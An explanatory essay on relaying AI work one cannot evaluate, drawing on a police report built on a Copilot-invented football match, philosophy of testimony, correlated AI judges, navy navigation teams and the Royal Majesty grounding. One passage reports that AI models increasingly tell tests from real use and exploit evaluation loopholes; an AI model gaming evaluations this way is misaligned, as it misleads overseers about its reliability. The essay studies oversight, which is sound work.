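# Oversight when people pass on AI work they cannot evaluate

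## What it means to pass on work one cannot evaluate

AI systems now write legal research, police intelligence, medical advice, software and mathematical proofs. Many of the people who sign, file or act on this work cannot tell whether it is right. They depend on it much as a patient depends on a doctor, which raises the questions of who would notice a mistake and who would be responsible for it.

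Birmingham's Safety Advisory Group was deciding whether supporters of the Israeli football club Maccabi Tel Aviv could attend a Europa League match in the city. West Midlands Police, a British force, sent the group a report that mentioned an earlier match between Maccabi and West Ham United, which had never taken place. Microsoft's AI assistant Copilot had made it up, as Computing's *West Midlands police admit AI error* recounts, and the claim helped to justify a ban on the visiting fans. The chief constable, Craig Guildford, had told MPs that the force did not use AI. The Guardian's *West Midlands police chief apologises after AI error* (2026) reports that he apologised to them for that incorrect evidence.

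Somebody at the force had relayed Copilot's output. Relaying a machine's output means passing it on, as one's own work or with one's approval, without evaluating it. Evaluating an output means judging whether it is right by examining the output itself rather than trusting its source. An officer could evaluate Copilot's claim by looking for the West Ham match in a list of past fixtures. An officer who passes the claim on because Copilot is usually accurate is relaying it, even if that reasoning is sensible.

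People fail to evaluate for different reasons, and the reason determines what would help. Some lack the skill. *Claude for Excel is Transformative for Basic Spreadsheet Modeling and Analysis* (2026) describes beginners who may be unable to evaluate a spreadsheet that an AI has built for them and so must take its results on trust; an extra afternoon would not change that. Others lack the time. Lumbroso (2026), in *Cybernetic and Epistemic*, points to coding agents that ask a user to approve or deny a command when the user has no realistic way to assess its consequences in the time available. Still others lack access to the evidence, including evidence about how the work came about. Guildford wrote, in a letter that This is The Coast quotes, that he "had understood and been advised" that the match came from a Google search. No amount of skill or time would have led him to Copilot from there.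 (The match itself is another matter. Checking a fixture takes a few minutes and no training, so the force could have evaluated this claim and did not.)

### Competence and accountability

Competence is the ability to produce the work or recognise errors in it. It can belong to a person, a group, a procedure or a machine. Researchers who study distributed cognition hold that a group with its tools can remember and compute in ways that no single member does. Accountability means having to answer for a result and bear the consequences if it is wrong. People often take it on through a sign-off, a formal act such as a signature, an approval or a filing.

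The person who has to answer for an error can be far removed from the people best placed to catch it. Guildford had to answer to Parliament for the fictitious match, although he said others had misinformed him about its origin. The people who handled Copilot's answer before it went into the report had the best chance of catching the error.

Such a gap is harmless as long as the accountable person can get help from someone competent and act on what that person finds. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) states that overseers can intervene only if they understand enough to recognise that something needs correcting and have the control to correct it. It warns that without these, oversight makes people responsible for preventing harm but gives them no means of preventing it. An approval step does not supply the understanding. Lumbroso observes that a person who understands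 nothing about an output can satisfy a rule that requires only a yes or a no. He adds that a one-word approval can also follow real deliberation, so the form of the sign-off reveals little about how much understanding or thought went into it.

### Why dependence on others is normal

It is sometimes reasonable to pass on work one has not evaluated. In *Epistemic Dependence* (1985), the philosopher John Hardwig showed how little people could believe if they relied only on what they had evaluated themselves. He considers a layperson, B, who believes a claim because an expert, A, believes it. B has not carried out the inquiry behind the claim, may not be competent to do so, cannot assess A's evidence and perhaps cannot even understand it. Hardwig holds that B's belief is still rational if B has good reasons to believe that A has good reasons for it. A layperson who insisted on working everything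 out alone would end up with cruder and less reliable beliefs, so Hardwig concludes that it is sometimes irrational to think for oneself.

Experts depend on one another in the same way. Hardwig's example is a 1983 physics paper with 99 authors, which reported 47 sightings of short-lived "charmed" particles. Making and improving the equipment took about 50 person-years, and collecting the data took perhaps 50 more. Five groups in different places then divided the analysis, and many of the authors would not have known how a given number in the paper was produced. None of them could say "I know" of the result from their own evidence alone, but Hardwig suggests that they might say "we know".

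But he requires that the chain of people vouching for other people end with someone who has the evidence. The report of the West Ham match fails this condition. It relied on an officer who had relied on Copilot, and Copilot's claim had no evidence behind it because nobody had ever seen the match.

A well-known case by the philosopher Jennifer Lackey suggests that the people in the middle of the chain need not know what they pass on. Carter and Nickel quote it in full in *On Testimony and Transmission*. Stella, a devout fourth-grade teacher, believes in creationism on faith but thinks she has a duty to teach what the evidence supports. She prepares reliable notes from reliable books and tells her class that modern humans evolved from *Homo erectus*. The children come to know this, even though Stella does not believe it and therefore, on the usual view that knowledge requires belief, does not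 know it herself.

In *Testimonial knowledge and transmission* (1999), Lackey had already argued against the idea that testimony works like a bucket brigade, in which people can pass on only what they have. Paul Faulkner replied that Stella's case shows only that knowledge can skip a person in the chain, since the scientists she read did know. To answer him, Carter and Nickel imagine a particle whose discoverer and two expert referees report the finding accurately but reject it on religious grounds. Stella teaches the finding, and her students learn something true even though nobody in the chain before them believed it. Lackey holds that what matters is whether the words are reliable.

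Whether people can gain knowledge from an AI result that no person has established depends on how this dispute is settled. They can if reliable words are enough, but not if somebody in the chain must know. Stella, however, chose her sources carefully, and a user who relays a machine's output needs a comparable reason to think the machine is reliable.

### How a novice can judge an expert

Goldman (2001) argued in *Experts* that a novice who cannot follow an expert's reasons may still have other reasons to think the expert has good ones. He was answering Hardwig, who had called a layperson's trust in an expert blind. Goldman named five sources of evidence for choosing between rival experts: the arguments they offer, agreement among other experts, appraisal by other experts, the experts' interests and biases, and their track records. All five have counterparts for AI systems, though most are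 weaker.

Arguments help even a novice who cannot assess their premises. If one expert rebuts every point the other makes and the other never manages a rebuttal, that is some sign that the first knows more. Goldman trusted quick and smooth delivery much less, because a well-coached witness has it too. Language models produce fluent arguments for almost anything, so fluency loses most of its value as evidence. The reasoning a model displays also may not be the reasoning that produced its answer. Marchal, Chan and colleagues (2026) note in *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents* that it can be a plausible explanation for an output already fixed. Lumbroso cites experiments in which explanations made people more willing to accept an AI's answer whether it was right or wrong. People were better at telling right answers from wrong ones when they had a source they could check or could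 spot an inconsistency.

Agreement among experts is evidence only to the extent that they reached their views separately. If a thousand followers repeat a guru's view, their agreement adds no evidence beyond the guru's own. Goldman showed this with probabilities. Suppose an expert endorses 80% of true claims and 20% of false ones. The expert's endorsement multiplies the odds that a claim is true by four (80 divided by 20). A second expert of the same quality, working separately, multiplies the odds by four again, for a total of sixteen. A follower who repeats whatever the expert endorses leaves the odds unchanged, as does one who repeats only 40% of the expert's endorsements, if that rate is the same for true and false claims. Goldman calls either kind of follower a "non-discriminating reflector".

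AI models share training data, methods and many errors, though they do not quite follow one another. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, had ten AI judges (five models, each with two styles of prompt) decide which of two responses was better. They used the average correlation between the judges' errors, ρ, to calculate the equivalent number of independent judges with the formula n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ). With n = 10 and ρ = 0.21, the ten judges were equivalent to about 3.5 independent ones. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) reports a similar reduction for nine judges from seven model families. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that when models got a multiple-choice legal question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of fifteen models was right on 84.3% of questions, compared with 90.5%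 for the best single model, even though at least one of the fifteen had the right answer on 98.4%.

Asking a rival company's model to check the work may not help much. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found more shared error among models from the same developer, but Hossain and colleagues found that AI judges from different companies were about as correlated as judges from the same company. Mixing leading models with weaker ones did provide more independent evidence.

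Other experts appraise a doctor by granting credentials and a model by testing it. Developers publish many of the test results themselves, and *Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale* (2026) argues that companies cannot credibly grade their own work, while regulators rarely have the expertise to design the tests. Models also increasingly distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in evaluations, according to Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) in the *International AI Safety Report*. Another AI is a poor substitute for expert appraisers where taste and judgement matter. *Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science* (2026) compared AI ratings of research ideas with 25,139 expert ratings and found that the AI judges rated almost everything acceptable, including ideas that the experts marked down harshly.

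A source's interests are often the easiest thing for a novice to discover. Goldman cites a study of research on cancer drugs in which 38% of the studies sponsored by nonprofits reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those sponsored by drug companies. A developer's commercial interest in its model is just as visible. Training can introduce a subtler bias. An agent that learns what its supervisor accepts "has learned the supervisor, not the task", as Lumbroso puts it, and no disclosure form would reveal this.

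Goldman suggests that an expert's track record may be the novice's best evidence, and it is also the kind of evidence that applies best to AI. Few people can predict an eclipse, but anyone in the right place at the right time can see whether it happens, so a novice can repeatedly confirm that an expert was right. A user can test an AI system without waiting for new cases by running it on hundreds of old ones whose outcomes are known. It is harder to infer from that record how the system will do on the next task. Bengio and colleagues describe performance as "jagged" because leading systems excel at some difficult tasks and fail at others that look simpler. A good record on contracts is weak evidence of how a system will do on tax, and an old version's record may not apply to a new version at all.

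### Checking work without redoing it

A person who cannot evaluate a whole piece of work may still be able to check parts of it or check it from the outside. People commonly do this in five ways.

- Sampling: someone competent examines a few items in full. This gives an estimate of the error rate, but rare errors slip through. If 1% of items are wrong, a random sample of 100 has about a 37% chance of containing none of them.
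- Consistency checks: a model that asserts both a claim and its negation must be wrong about one of them, as *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026) points out, and the user need not know which. A model that is wrong in the same way every time passes.
- A second source: the user looks for the same fact elsewhere, as with the fixture list.
- Track record: the user relies on how the system did on similar work with known outcomes.
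- A mechanical checker: a program tests the work against fixed rules. A proof checker such as Lean verifies each step of a proof written in a formal language, though it cannot tell whether the theorem is the one its user meant to prove.

The value of a second check depends on its independence, meaning that it does not draw on the source it is meant to test. Suppose a piece of work contains 1,000 errors and each of two checks misses 10% of them. The first check misses 100. If the second is equally likely to catch any error, whether or not the first caught it, it misses 10 of those 100, so the two together miss 1% of the errors. If both checks copy the same source, the second misses the same 100, so the two together still miss 10%.

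Most real pairs of checks fall somewhere between independence and complete overlap. For two checks that each miss 10%, the share that both miss is 1% plus 9% times the correlation between their misses. Hossain and colleagues measured an average correlation of 0.56 among three leading models from different companies, each 91–93% accurate, which erred together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. At that correlation, the two checks would both miss about 6%. These models did not copy one another's answers, so avoiding a common source is necessary for the 1% figure but not sufficient. Hard questions were not an obvious explanation either. When the researchers adjusted for difficulty, based on how weaker models performed, the correlation among leading models on the same test hardly changed.

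A human reviewer can lose independence too. People may monitor a system less than its reliability warrants (automation complacency) or follow its advice instead of looking at the evidence (automation bias). Either way, the reviewer starts to miss the same errors as the machine. Scalable oversight, the search for methods that let people supervise AI on work too hard or too plentiful to judge unaided, raises the same concern because many of those methods use one model to check another.

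When someone on a ship's bridge or in a law office passes on a machine's work without being able to evaluate it, whether that work deserves trust depends on who or what could have caught an error, whether that check was independent of the machine, and who was accountable for the result.

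## Ship navigation teams and airliner cockpits

In the 1980s the cognitive scientist Edwin Hutchins studied how crews navigated US Navy ships. Many of the sailors passed on numbers without evaluating them, and nobody on the bridge followed everything that went into calculating the ship's position. The teams still navigated well, and Hutchins wanted to explain how.

In *Cognition in the Wild*, Hutchins (1995) recounts boarding a Navy ship in November 1980 to study the men who ran its steam plant. After most of a week below the waterline, he went up to the bridge for the last hours of the voyage into Seattle. He logged 61 engine and helm commands in 75 minutes, but the navigation team interested him more. In 1984, as a civilian scientist at a Navy research centre in San Diego, he was free to study whatever he liked and chose navigation. His main ship was a helicopter carrier, to which he gives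 the pseudonym *Palau*.

Hutchins first wanted to study how individuals think outside the laboratory. After his first period at sea, he decided that the individual was too small a unit to study and began treating the team and its tools as one system that computes. A compass direction becomes a spoken number, then an entry in a log, then a pencil line on a chart. Each step changes the form of the information, and together the steps produce the ship's position. Hutchins takes no position on what happens inside each sailor's head, except that it is part of this larger computation. He also does not think that groups always do better than individuals. In his computer simulations of communicating groups, more communication did not always help.

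### One position fix

On the open sea one person can navigate alone. Near land the Navy uses a team of up to ten, who usually fix the ship's position every three minutes. Charles Bazerman, in Keller and Bazerman's *Review Symposium* (1996), and Hutchins, in *Imagining the Cognitive Life of Things*, describe the steps:

1. The navigators choose three landmarks in well-separated directions, so that the lines they draw later will cross at steep angles.
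2. A sailor announces the moment for the sighting over a phone circuit. Two bearing takers, one on each side of the ship, aim telescopic sights at the landmarks and read off the compass direction, or bearing, of each.
3. The bearing takers report the bearings by phone as three-digit numbers.
4. A recorder writes the numbers in a log and repeats them aloud.
5. The plotter sets each bearing on a tool like a protractor, lines the tool up with the landmark on the chart and draws a line. If the bearing is right, the ship is somewhere on that line.
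6. The three lines form a triangle, which marks the ship's position.

Two lines would be enough to fix the ship's position if every bearing were right, but they nearly always cross somewhere even when one is wrong, so a third is needed to expose the error. If the landmark is two nautical miles away and the bearing is off by one degree, the line misses the ship by about 65 metres and the triangle grows slightly. If the bearing taker reports 237 instead of 273, the line misses by more than two kilometres. The plotter can tell from the triangle alone that something is wrong, but not which bearing. Hutchins remarks that a navigator's anxiety is generally proportional to the size of the triangle.

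The three bearings are not fully independent, because they all rely on the ship's gyrocompass. If it is off by three degrees, all three lines swing by three degrees in the same direction. This usually enlarges the triangle too, but when the ship lies on the circle that passes through the three landmarks, the wrong lines meet at a single point, and the chart shows a perfect fix in the wrong place. The triangle is therefore a better check on the bearing takers than on the compass.

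The team has other checks that do not share this weakness. One sailor measures the depth of the water during each fix, and a depth that doesn't match the chart would reveal a bad position even if the three lines met perfectly. The team also sometimes compares the visual fix with radar and dead reckoning, which projects the ship's last position forward using its heading and speed. A commenter in the mariners' forum thread *The Technology of Team Navigation*, recalling Navy bridges from 1972 to 1987, says a second team elsewhere on the ship plotted the position by radar at the same time.

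The plotter relays the bearings in the sense that he draws each line from a number somebody else read. But he has two good reasons to trust the number. The bearing taker is looking at the landmark, so the chain of people behind the number ends with someone who has the evidence, as Hardwig required. The plotter will also see within a minute or so whether the number fits with two others.

### How the teams caught their errors

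In *Learning from Error*, Seifert and Hutchins (1989) report on teams they observed aboard several ships, partly with audio and video recordings. All the teams did their job satisfactorily. Individual sailors made errors at a surprisingly high rate, but their teams detected and corrected virtually all of them, and someone who saw only the finished plot would not have suspected how many errors there had been. Seifert and Hutchins give no counts, so readers cannot calculate an error rate. Their notes would also omit any error that both they and the team overlooked.

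They regard such errors as inevitable, partly because people get tired or distracted, but also because experienced sailors leave and their replacements can learn to work with the team only by doing so. A navigation team must therefore train newcomers while it navigates the ship.

According to Seifert and Hutchins, detecting an error takes access, knowledge, attention and perspective. Access means being able to observe the mistake or some trace of it. Sailors who work within sight and earshot of one another catch more errors for this reason, and the University of St Andrews' *Career Trajectory Through Different Roles* notes that the bridge's layout lets senior sailors oversee, help or take over from junior ones. Knowledge means knowing how to do the work or at least having some expectation of the result. Attention can run short at busy times, when people make more mistakes and have less time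 to watch one another.

Perspective matters because people with different jobs notice different things about the same number. A bearing taker may treat 273 as three digits on a scale, while the plotter sees a direction, almost due west, and knows that a line in that direction has to pass close to the ship.

One of their examples shows how knowledge helps. At noon, with the ship directly west of the harbour entrance, someone asked a novice how far west they should go to be back by 1600. He measured how far the ship could travel in an hour and marked off four such lengths from the harbour, which put his mark far to the west of the ship. Suppose the ship was 10 miles out and travelled at 10 knots. The novice's mark would be 40 miles out, so the ship would reach it at 1500 and return to harbour at 1900. In fact, the ship could travel only 40 miles by 1600, and it would need 10 of those to get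 home from its noon position. That leaves 30 miles, enough to go 15 miles further west and come back. The ship should therefore turn round 25 miles out, at 1330, to reach the harbour at 1600.

A more experienced quartermaster was watching and objected that the ship could not keep going west to that point and still be back in time. He did not need to redo the calculation to see this. Seifert and Hutchins think an expert in his place may also see that the novice went wrong because he had solved a more familiar problem, how far the ship is from a given place, and did not know how to adapt it. An expert who understands the mistake can correct the novice's understanding as well as the chart.

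### Careers that follow the data

The quartermaster could recognise a beginner's mistake because he had been a beginner. Sailors in the Navy teams start by collecting data, which is the simplest work, and move on to processing it. Bearing takers, for example, pass bearings to the plotter and can become plotters as they gain experience. The person who receives a number has therefore done the job that produced it. If a line falls in the wrong place, the plotter knows from experience how people transpose digits or mistake one landmark for another.

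Seifert and Hutchins say that such systems need not have this match between careers and data, and that apparently nobody planned it here. Even so, it means that people with access to an error usually know enough to recognise it. AcaWiki's summary of an earlier chapter by Hutchins, *The technology of team navigation*, says that shared knowledge keeps the team working when one member fails.

No supervisor has ever held a machine's job, so a supervisor's experience no longer fits the work when a machine produces the number. An experienced officer may know how to take bearings by hand, but that does little to help him predict how a satellite receiver or a language model will go wrong. West Midlands Police had this problem with Copilot, which described a football match that never took place. A senior officer who has written intelligence reports knows that a junior officer might get a date or a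 score wrong, but he has much less reason to suspect that the whole match was made up.

But only one of the two parts of Seifert and Hutchins's knowledge condition depends on having done the job. A person can also detect an error by knowing what the result should look like. The plotter would notice an oversized triangle even if a machine had taken the bearings. Bazerman adds that experienced navigators can feel that a plotted position is wrong because they develop a physical sense of how their ship is moving. When a machine does the work, they mostly lose the ability to diagnose the error. They can tell that the machine's position is wrong but have little idea why, or which of its other outputs to distrust.

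If a machine both takes the bearings and plots the position, the crew sees only a dot on a screen, and nobody can overhear a bad bearing or watch the triangle of position lines grow. The crew of the *Royal Majesty*, a cruise ship that ran aground in 1995, relied on a display of this kind. Over the years, a navy or company that gives the beginners' job to a machine also runs out of senior people who have done that job, and loses much of the knowledge that a team needs to check the machine or work without it.

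### Meter readers and evaluators

The bearing takers were the weakest point in the teams' error checking. Seifert and Hutchins compare them to "meter readers" because they often reported a number without thinking about the direction it represented. They knew what the bearings were for but had little reason to think about it. A sailor who is facing west and reports a bearing of 093, just south of east, could catch the mistake by thinking about which way he is facing. If he doesn't, he passes the error on to the plotter.

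The compass showed the bearing taker only part of its scale. Seifert and Hutchins suggest displaying all 360 degrees to remind him that the number is a direction. They also warn that a sailor who knows what the bearing should be may start to see what he expects. The bearing taker's lack of interest in the plot lets errors through, but it also keeps his reading independent of the plot. If the plotter told him where the ship should be, his bearings would be more plausible but weaker evidence of the ship's actual position.

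Anyone who reviews a machine's work faces the same trade-off. A reviewer who sees the machine's answer first can concentrate on whether it is plausible, but a reviewer who reaches a judgement before seeing the answer provides a more independent check.

Some ships also had an evaluator, a qualified navigator who took no part in the calculations but watched how the team did them and how well the result matched the world outside. An evaluator meets all four conditions unusually well because he can see the work, knows how to do it, has no other task competing for his attention and looks at the work from outside. Seifert and Hutchins see the same role in a ship's captain and in the senior captain of an airliner, whose job is more to monitor the work than to do it.

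The arrangement takes a skilled person away from the work, so the team may make more errors. An evaluator who looks mainly at the finished result also finds errors later than someone working alongside the bearing takers would. Seifert and Hutchins knew of no way to measure whether the benefits outweigh these drawbacks.

### An arrangement that nobody designed

*Organizing Work by Adaptation* (Hutchins, 1991) analyses an incident in which an engineering breakdown disabled an important piece of navigation equipment while a large ship was entering a harbour. The team suddenly had a different task and no plan for dividing it up. They tried one way after another of doing the calculations and sharing them out, in what Hutchins describes as a rather chaotic search, and eventually settled into a stable arrangement.

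The division of mental work emerged as each sailor adapted to the demands immediately in front of him, without anyone consciously planning it. Together, these adaptations produced an efficient system that in retrospect looked like the work of a good designer, though some other parts of the solution did come from conscious thought. Hutchins concludes that the organisation discovered the solution before any of its members did. They may have understood it later, once it was already in use.

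This is Hutchins's best evidence that a group can have a competence that none of its members has, but it should not reassure anyone about arrangements between people and AI that nobody has thought through. While the new division of labour was taking shape, no one understood it well enough to approve it. The team could judge it only by its results, which come quickly in navigation. Navigators can see whether their lines meet on the chart, and the ship's surroundings soon reveal a bad position. An office that gradually reorganises itself around an AI system may adapt just as smoothly and not find out for years whether the work is any good.

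### How an airliner's cockpit remembers a speed

Hutchins, who is also a qualified commercial pilot, later studied airline crews and observed more than 100 flights from the cockpit. His *How a Cockpit Remembers Its Speeds* describes how the two pilots of a McDonnell Douglas MD-80, a mid-sized jet, prepare to land.

An airliner's wings suit fast flight. To fly slowly enough to land, the crew extends slats at the front of the wings and flaps at the back, which enlarge the wings and increase their lift at low speed. Each slat and flap setting has a minimum safe speed. Below it, the aircraft is too close to a stall, in which the wings no longer hold it up. A heavier aircraft needs higher speeds, so the crew must work them out for each landing, and a mistake can be fatal.

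The pilots look up and mark their speeds 25 to 30 minutes before landing, while they still have time. The pilot who is not flying reads the aircraft's weight from a gauge, 121,600 lb in Hutchins's example. He then turns to the 122,000 lb card in a booklet that has one card for roughly every 2,000 lb. The card gives a minimum speed of 227 knots with slats and flaps retracted, and lower speeds as they extend, down to 128 knots for landing with the flaps at 40 degrees. He places the card where both pilots can see it and reads the speeds aloud, and the other pilot repeats them. Each pilot then slides four small markers, called speed bugs, around the edge of his own airspeed dial to 227, 177, 152 and 128 knots.

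From then on the pilots hardly need the numbers. As the aircraft slows and the needle approaches a marker, the pilot flying calls for the next flap setting and the other pilot moves the lever. Pilots usually describe speed bugs as memory aids, but Hutchins argues that the bugs replace a memory task with the easier one of seeing whether a needle has reached a marker, and leave the pilots' memories no better. He says that the cockpit as a whole remembers the speeds. In *Distributed Cognition*, Hollan, Hutchins and Kirsh (2000) describe this as spreading thought over time as well as over people and objects, because work the crew does in a quiet period changes what it has to do in a busy one.

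The crew also has several ways to catch a mistake. During the final approach, a checklist item requires each pilot to compare the markers on his own dial with those on the other pilot's dial and with the speeds on the card. Both then confirm aloud that they have. At 500 feet, the pilot who is not flying calls out how far the aircraft is above or below its target speed.

### The wrong card

Suppose the pilot reads the weight correctly but turns to the card for 102,000 lb, which lists speeds that are too low. Lift increases with the square of speed, so the minimum speeds vary roughly with the square root of the weight. The landing speed on the wrong card would be about 117 knots, which is 11 knots too slow. The pilot reads out 117, his colleague repeats it, and both set their dials to match.

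| What the pilots compare | With the wrong card | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Speed read aloud and speed repeated | 117 and 117 | Pass |
| Marker on the left dial and marker on the right | 117 and 117 | Pass |
| Markers on the dials and speeds on the card | 117 and 117 | Pass |
| Speed of the aircraft and target speed at 500 feet | 117 and 117 | Pass |
| Weight on the card and weight on the gauge | 102,000 lb and 121,600 lb | Fail |

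The first four comparisons are still worth making because they would catch a pilot who misheard a number or put a marker in the wrong place. But all their numbers come from the same card, so they cannot reveal that the card is the wrong one, however carefully the pilots make them. In this respect, the two pilots are like Goldman's followers, who add no support for the guru's claim by repeating it.

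Comparing the card with the weight gauge can reveal that the pilot chose the wrong card, because the gauge reading does not depend on that choice. The comparison is easy, since each card has its weight printed on it and pilots normally put it a few inches below the gauge. However, the checklist item covers only the markers and the card. Hutchins says that pilots may look at the weight again when they extend the slats, depending on how much time they have and whether they feel that things are going well. A hurried crew that suspects nothing is therefore the least likely to look.

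This check shows only whether the pilot chose the right card for the weight on the gauge. If the gauge is wrong, the card will match the wrong weight. To catch that error, the crew needs a source that does not rely on the gauge, which an experienced pilot may have in memory. Hutchins suggests that pilots compare the speeds with those they would expect for an aircraft of that weight. Someone who has landed an MD-80 many times might find 117 knots suspiciously slow, but not if they have always accepted the numbers without thinking about them.

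A real accident happened in a similar way on 12 March 2003, when an aircraft's tail struck the runway during take-off from Auckland, New Zealand. Defense Daily's *Transcription Mistake Led to Tailstrike Accident* traces the accident to a 2 that should have been a 3 on the card of speeds. It warns that hurried or distracted crews can bypass several defences against such errors, and that a computer may accept wrong data without checking it.

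Designers can also remove a check by accident. Pilots use the airspeed dial in ways its makers never intended. An orange marker on the dial shows the target speed, and its base is about ten knots wide. If the needle points to any part of the base, the aircraft is within five knots of the target. The pilot who is not flying must speak up if the difference is larger than that. An engineer who had written the specifications for a similar Boeing instrument told Hutchins that they did not mention the width of the base.

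When manufacturers replaced the dial with a digital strip of numbers, pilots lost features they had been using, according to Hollan and colleagues. Hollan and colleagues blame designers who had not studied closely enough how pilots used the dial. Boeing later put a digital copy of the old dial into the 737-700. The weight on the speed card could be lost in the same way. A computer that displayed landing speeds without the weight they were based on would keep the crew from choosing the wrong card, but it would also remove the easiest way to notice that the computer had the wrong weight.

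### Whether a team can think

Hutchins's descriptions of the bridge and the cockpit have impressed even his critics. Many of them think that only the people in a team or cockpit compute, remember or know things, not the team or cockpit itself.

The philosopher John Searle devised the best-known argument for a view of this kind, although his target was computers. Katherine Hayles retells it in the National Humanities Center's *Distributing/Disturbing the Chinese Room* (2009). A person who understands no Chinese sits in a locked room with baskets of Chinese symbols and a rule book in English. People outside pass in questions in Chinese. The person uses the rules to match symbols by shape and passes out other symbols, which happen to be good answers. To those outside, the room seems to understand Chinese, though the person inside does not. Searle concludes that a computer running a program does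 not understand anything either, because it too only manipulates symbols by rule and, in his words, "has a syntax, but no semantics".

An obvious reply is that the person is only one part of the room, and the whole room might understand Chinese. Searle answers that the baskets and the rule book do not understand Chinese any more than the person does, so adding them does not produce understanding.

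Hutchins reads the story differently. He compares the room to a ship's bridge, where a person with limited knowledge uses tools made by other people, and the whole system can do what the person cannot. The room can answer questions in Chinese even though the person inside cannot, which shows that the abilities of a system can differ from those of the people in it. He thinks cognitive science has overlooked this difference. In UCSD's *Cognition in the Wild Ch. 9*, a summary for students, he describes the field's mistake as assuming that social systems have the same cognitive properties as the people in them. Researchers saw people using symbols, charts and rules to solve problems and assumed that the symbols and rules were inside the people's heads.

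Searle was asking whether anything in the room understands Chinese, and Hutchins's reading does not quite answer him, because it shows only that the room can do something the person cannot. Hayles says that the room can be said to know Chinese "at least in a behavioral sense", and she concedes that this changes the meaning of "know". She also counts the rule book, the basket and even the slot in the door as taking part in cognition, and many readers will feel that a theory that calls a door slot a "cognizer" must contain a mistake.

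Other critics accept Hutchins's observations but reject the conclusions he draws from them. Shalizi, in *Naval Collective Intelligence*, argues that the chart is a piece of paper the quartermaster uses, as anyone might use a notebook, and not part of the ship's mind. Shalizi finds no representation in the book that seems to belong to the team rather than to a particular person. Button (1997), in *Book Review*, admires the account of navigation but says it would describe the navigators' work just as convincingly without any of the cognitive vocabulary.

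Hutchins's strongest reply to Shalizi is the crew that lost its equipment, because its new division of labour existed before anyone had thought of it. Shalizi could answer that each sailor solved a small problem, which ordinary psychology can explain, and that the useful result was partly luck. The evidence does not settle the matter, but deciding whether to trust a ship's position does not depend on settling it. Both sides agree that the bearing taker could not have produced the fix alone, that the plotter could catch the bearing taker's errors, and that checking the triangle could not reveal every compass error.

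They need not disagree about who is accountable either. Bruno Latour, another contributor to the symposium in which Keller and Bazerman reviewed the book, observes that psychology places thought inside an individual mind partly to have someone to hold responsible. A ship has such a person even when the thinking is spread across ten sailors, a compass and a chart. If the ship runs aground, the captain has to answer for it and can lose command, whether the error lay with one sailor or, as Hutchins would say, with the system.

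The captain did not take the bearings or draw the lines, and may not have evaluated a given fix. But a captain who doubts the position can check the chart, look out of the window, ask for the depth or wait three minutes for new bearings.

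## The grounding of the Royal Majesty, 1995

On the evening of 10 June 1995, the cruise ship *Royal Majesty*, carrying 1,509 people from Bermuda to Boston, ran aground on a shoal near Nantucket Island, Massachusetts. It was about 17 nautical miles west of where its officers believed it was. The captain had looked at the chart about 15 minutes earlier and found the ship on course. No one was injured, but repairs and lost revenue came to about $7 million.

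The Royal Majesty, a modern ship with experienced officers, went far off course in clear weather and calm seas without anyone on board noticing. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigated, and its report *Grounding of the Panamanian Passenger Ship Royal Majesty* (1997) traces the error to a cable on the roof of the bridge.

### How the ship lost its position

The ship left Bermuda at noon on 9 June. Half an hour later the navigator compared the positions given by its two radio navigation systems. GPS calculates a position from satellite signals, while the older Loran-C uses stations on land and works best near the coast. The positions were within about a mile of each other, a normal difference so far from the United States.

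At 12:52 the cable to the GPS antenna began to separate, and from about 13:11 the receiver had no satellite signal at all. It kept producing positions because the cruise line had set it to fall back on dead reckoning from the last known position, which ignored the wind and sea pushing the ship sideways. Degani, in *The Grounding of the Royal Majesty*, puts the error at about half a mile per hour. Over 33 hours that comes to nearly 17 miles.

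The receiver's two warnings were a one-second chirp, about as loud as a wristwatch's, and a display of the codes SOL and DR, which meant that it had no satellite position and was using dead reckoning. The codes stayed on the screen for the rest of the voyage, but they were tiny and the receiver was in the chart room, behind the console where the officers worked. All the watch officers knew what the codes meant, but all testified that they had not seen them. The receiver also had a switch for a louder external alarm, which the installer had not connected.

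The autopilot could have caught the failure by reading the label that the GPS receiver attached to each position, which marked it valid or invalid. After the cable failed, the receiver marked its positions invalid. But STN Atlas, which made the autopilot, had not programmed it to read the label. Its designers expected a GPS receiver that lost its satellite signal to send blanks or stop sending. Raytheon, which made the receiver, assumed that other equipment would read the label. STN Atlas said that during the ship's construction it had heard that Loran-C would back up the GPS, but had heard nothing about dead reckoning.

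Second, the autopilot did its own dead reckoning and sounded a loud alarm if the result was more than 200 metres from the GPS position. This check was useful as long as the GPS position came from satellites. Once the receiver switched to dead reckoning, both calculations used the same compass and speed log and gave practically the same answer, so the alarm did not sound for the whole 17 miles. Lützhöft and Dekker (2002) add in *On Your Watch* that the autopilot regularly updated its own calculation with the GPS position, which made the two even less independent.

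### From the receiver to the master

The master required his officers to plot the ship's position on a paper chart every hour. Hutchins's navy teams plotted from separate bearings, so a bad bearing showed up as an oversized triangle. The officers of the *Royal Majesty* instead plotted the latitude and longitude shown on the GPS display. The electronic map on the radar screen used the same data, so the pencil marks always matched the map. As the NTSB points out, the plotting did nothing to verify the GPS.

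By the second evening the ship should have been approaching the traffic lanes that keep ships bound for Boston clear of the Nantucket shoals. A row of buoys marks the lanes, starting with BA and then BB. The master wanted to know when the ship passed them, and he asked the chief officer about BA three times.

At about 18:45 the chief officer detected an object on the radar, seven miles away and just where the map showed BA. It passed a mile and a half to the left of the ship at 19:20, but the glare of the setting sun prevented him from seeing what it was. The object was probably AR, a buoy marking a wreck about 15 miles west-southwest of BA. The ship was by then about 15 miles off course in roughly the same direction, so AR appeared where BA should have been. When the master telephoned, the chief officer said the ship had passed BA and that he had detected it on radar. The master did not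 ask whether he had identified it by eye, and the chief officer did not mention that he hadn't.

The radar echo did not depend on the GPS and was good evidence that some object was there, but the chief officer's identification of the object did depend on the GPS. Lützhöft and Dekker think that he probably believed he had now checked his position by two independent means. He would have been right if he had recognised the buoy by its light, since BA flashes four times every 20 seconds and AR flashes every 2.5 seconds. Because he recognised it by its place on the map, the sighting could only confirm what the map already showed. At 20:00 he handed over to the second officer without explaining how he had identified the buoy.

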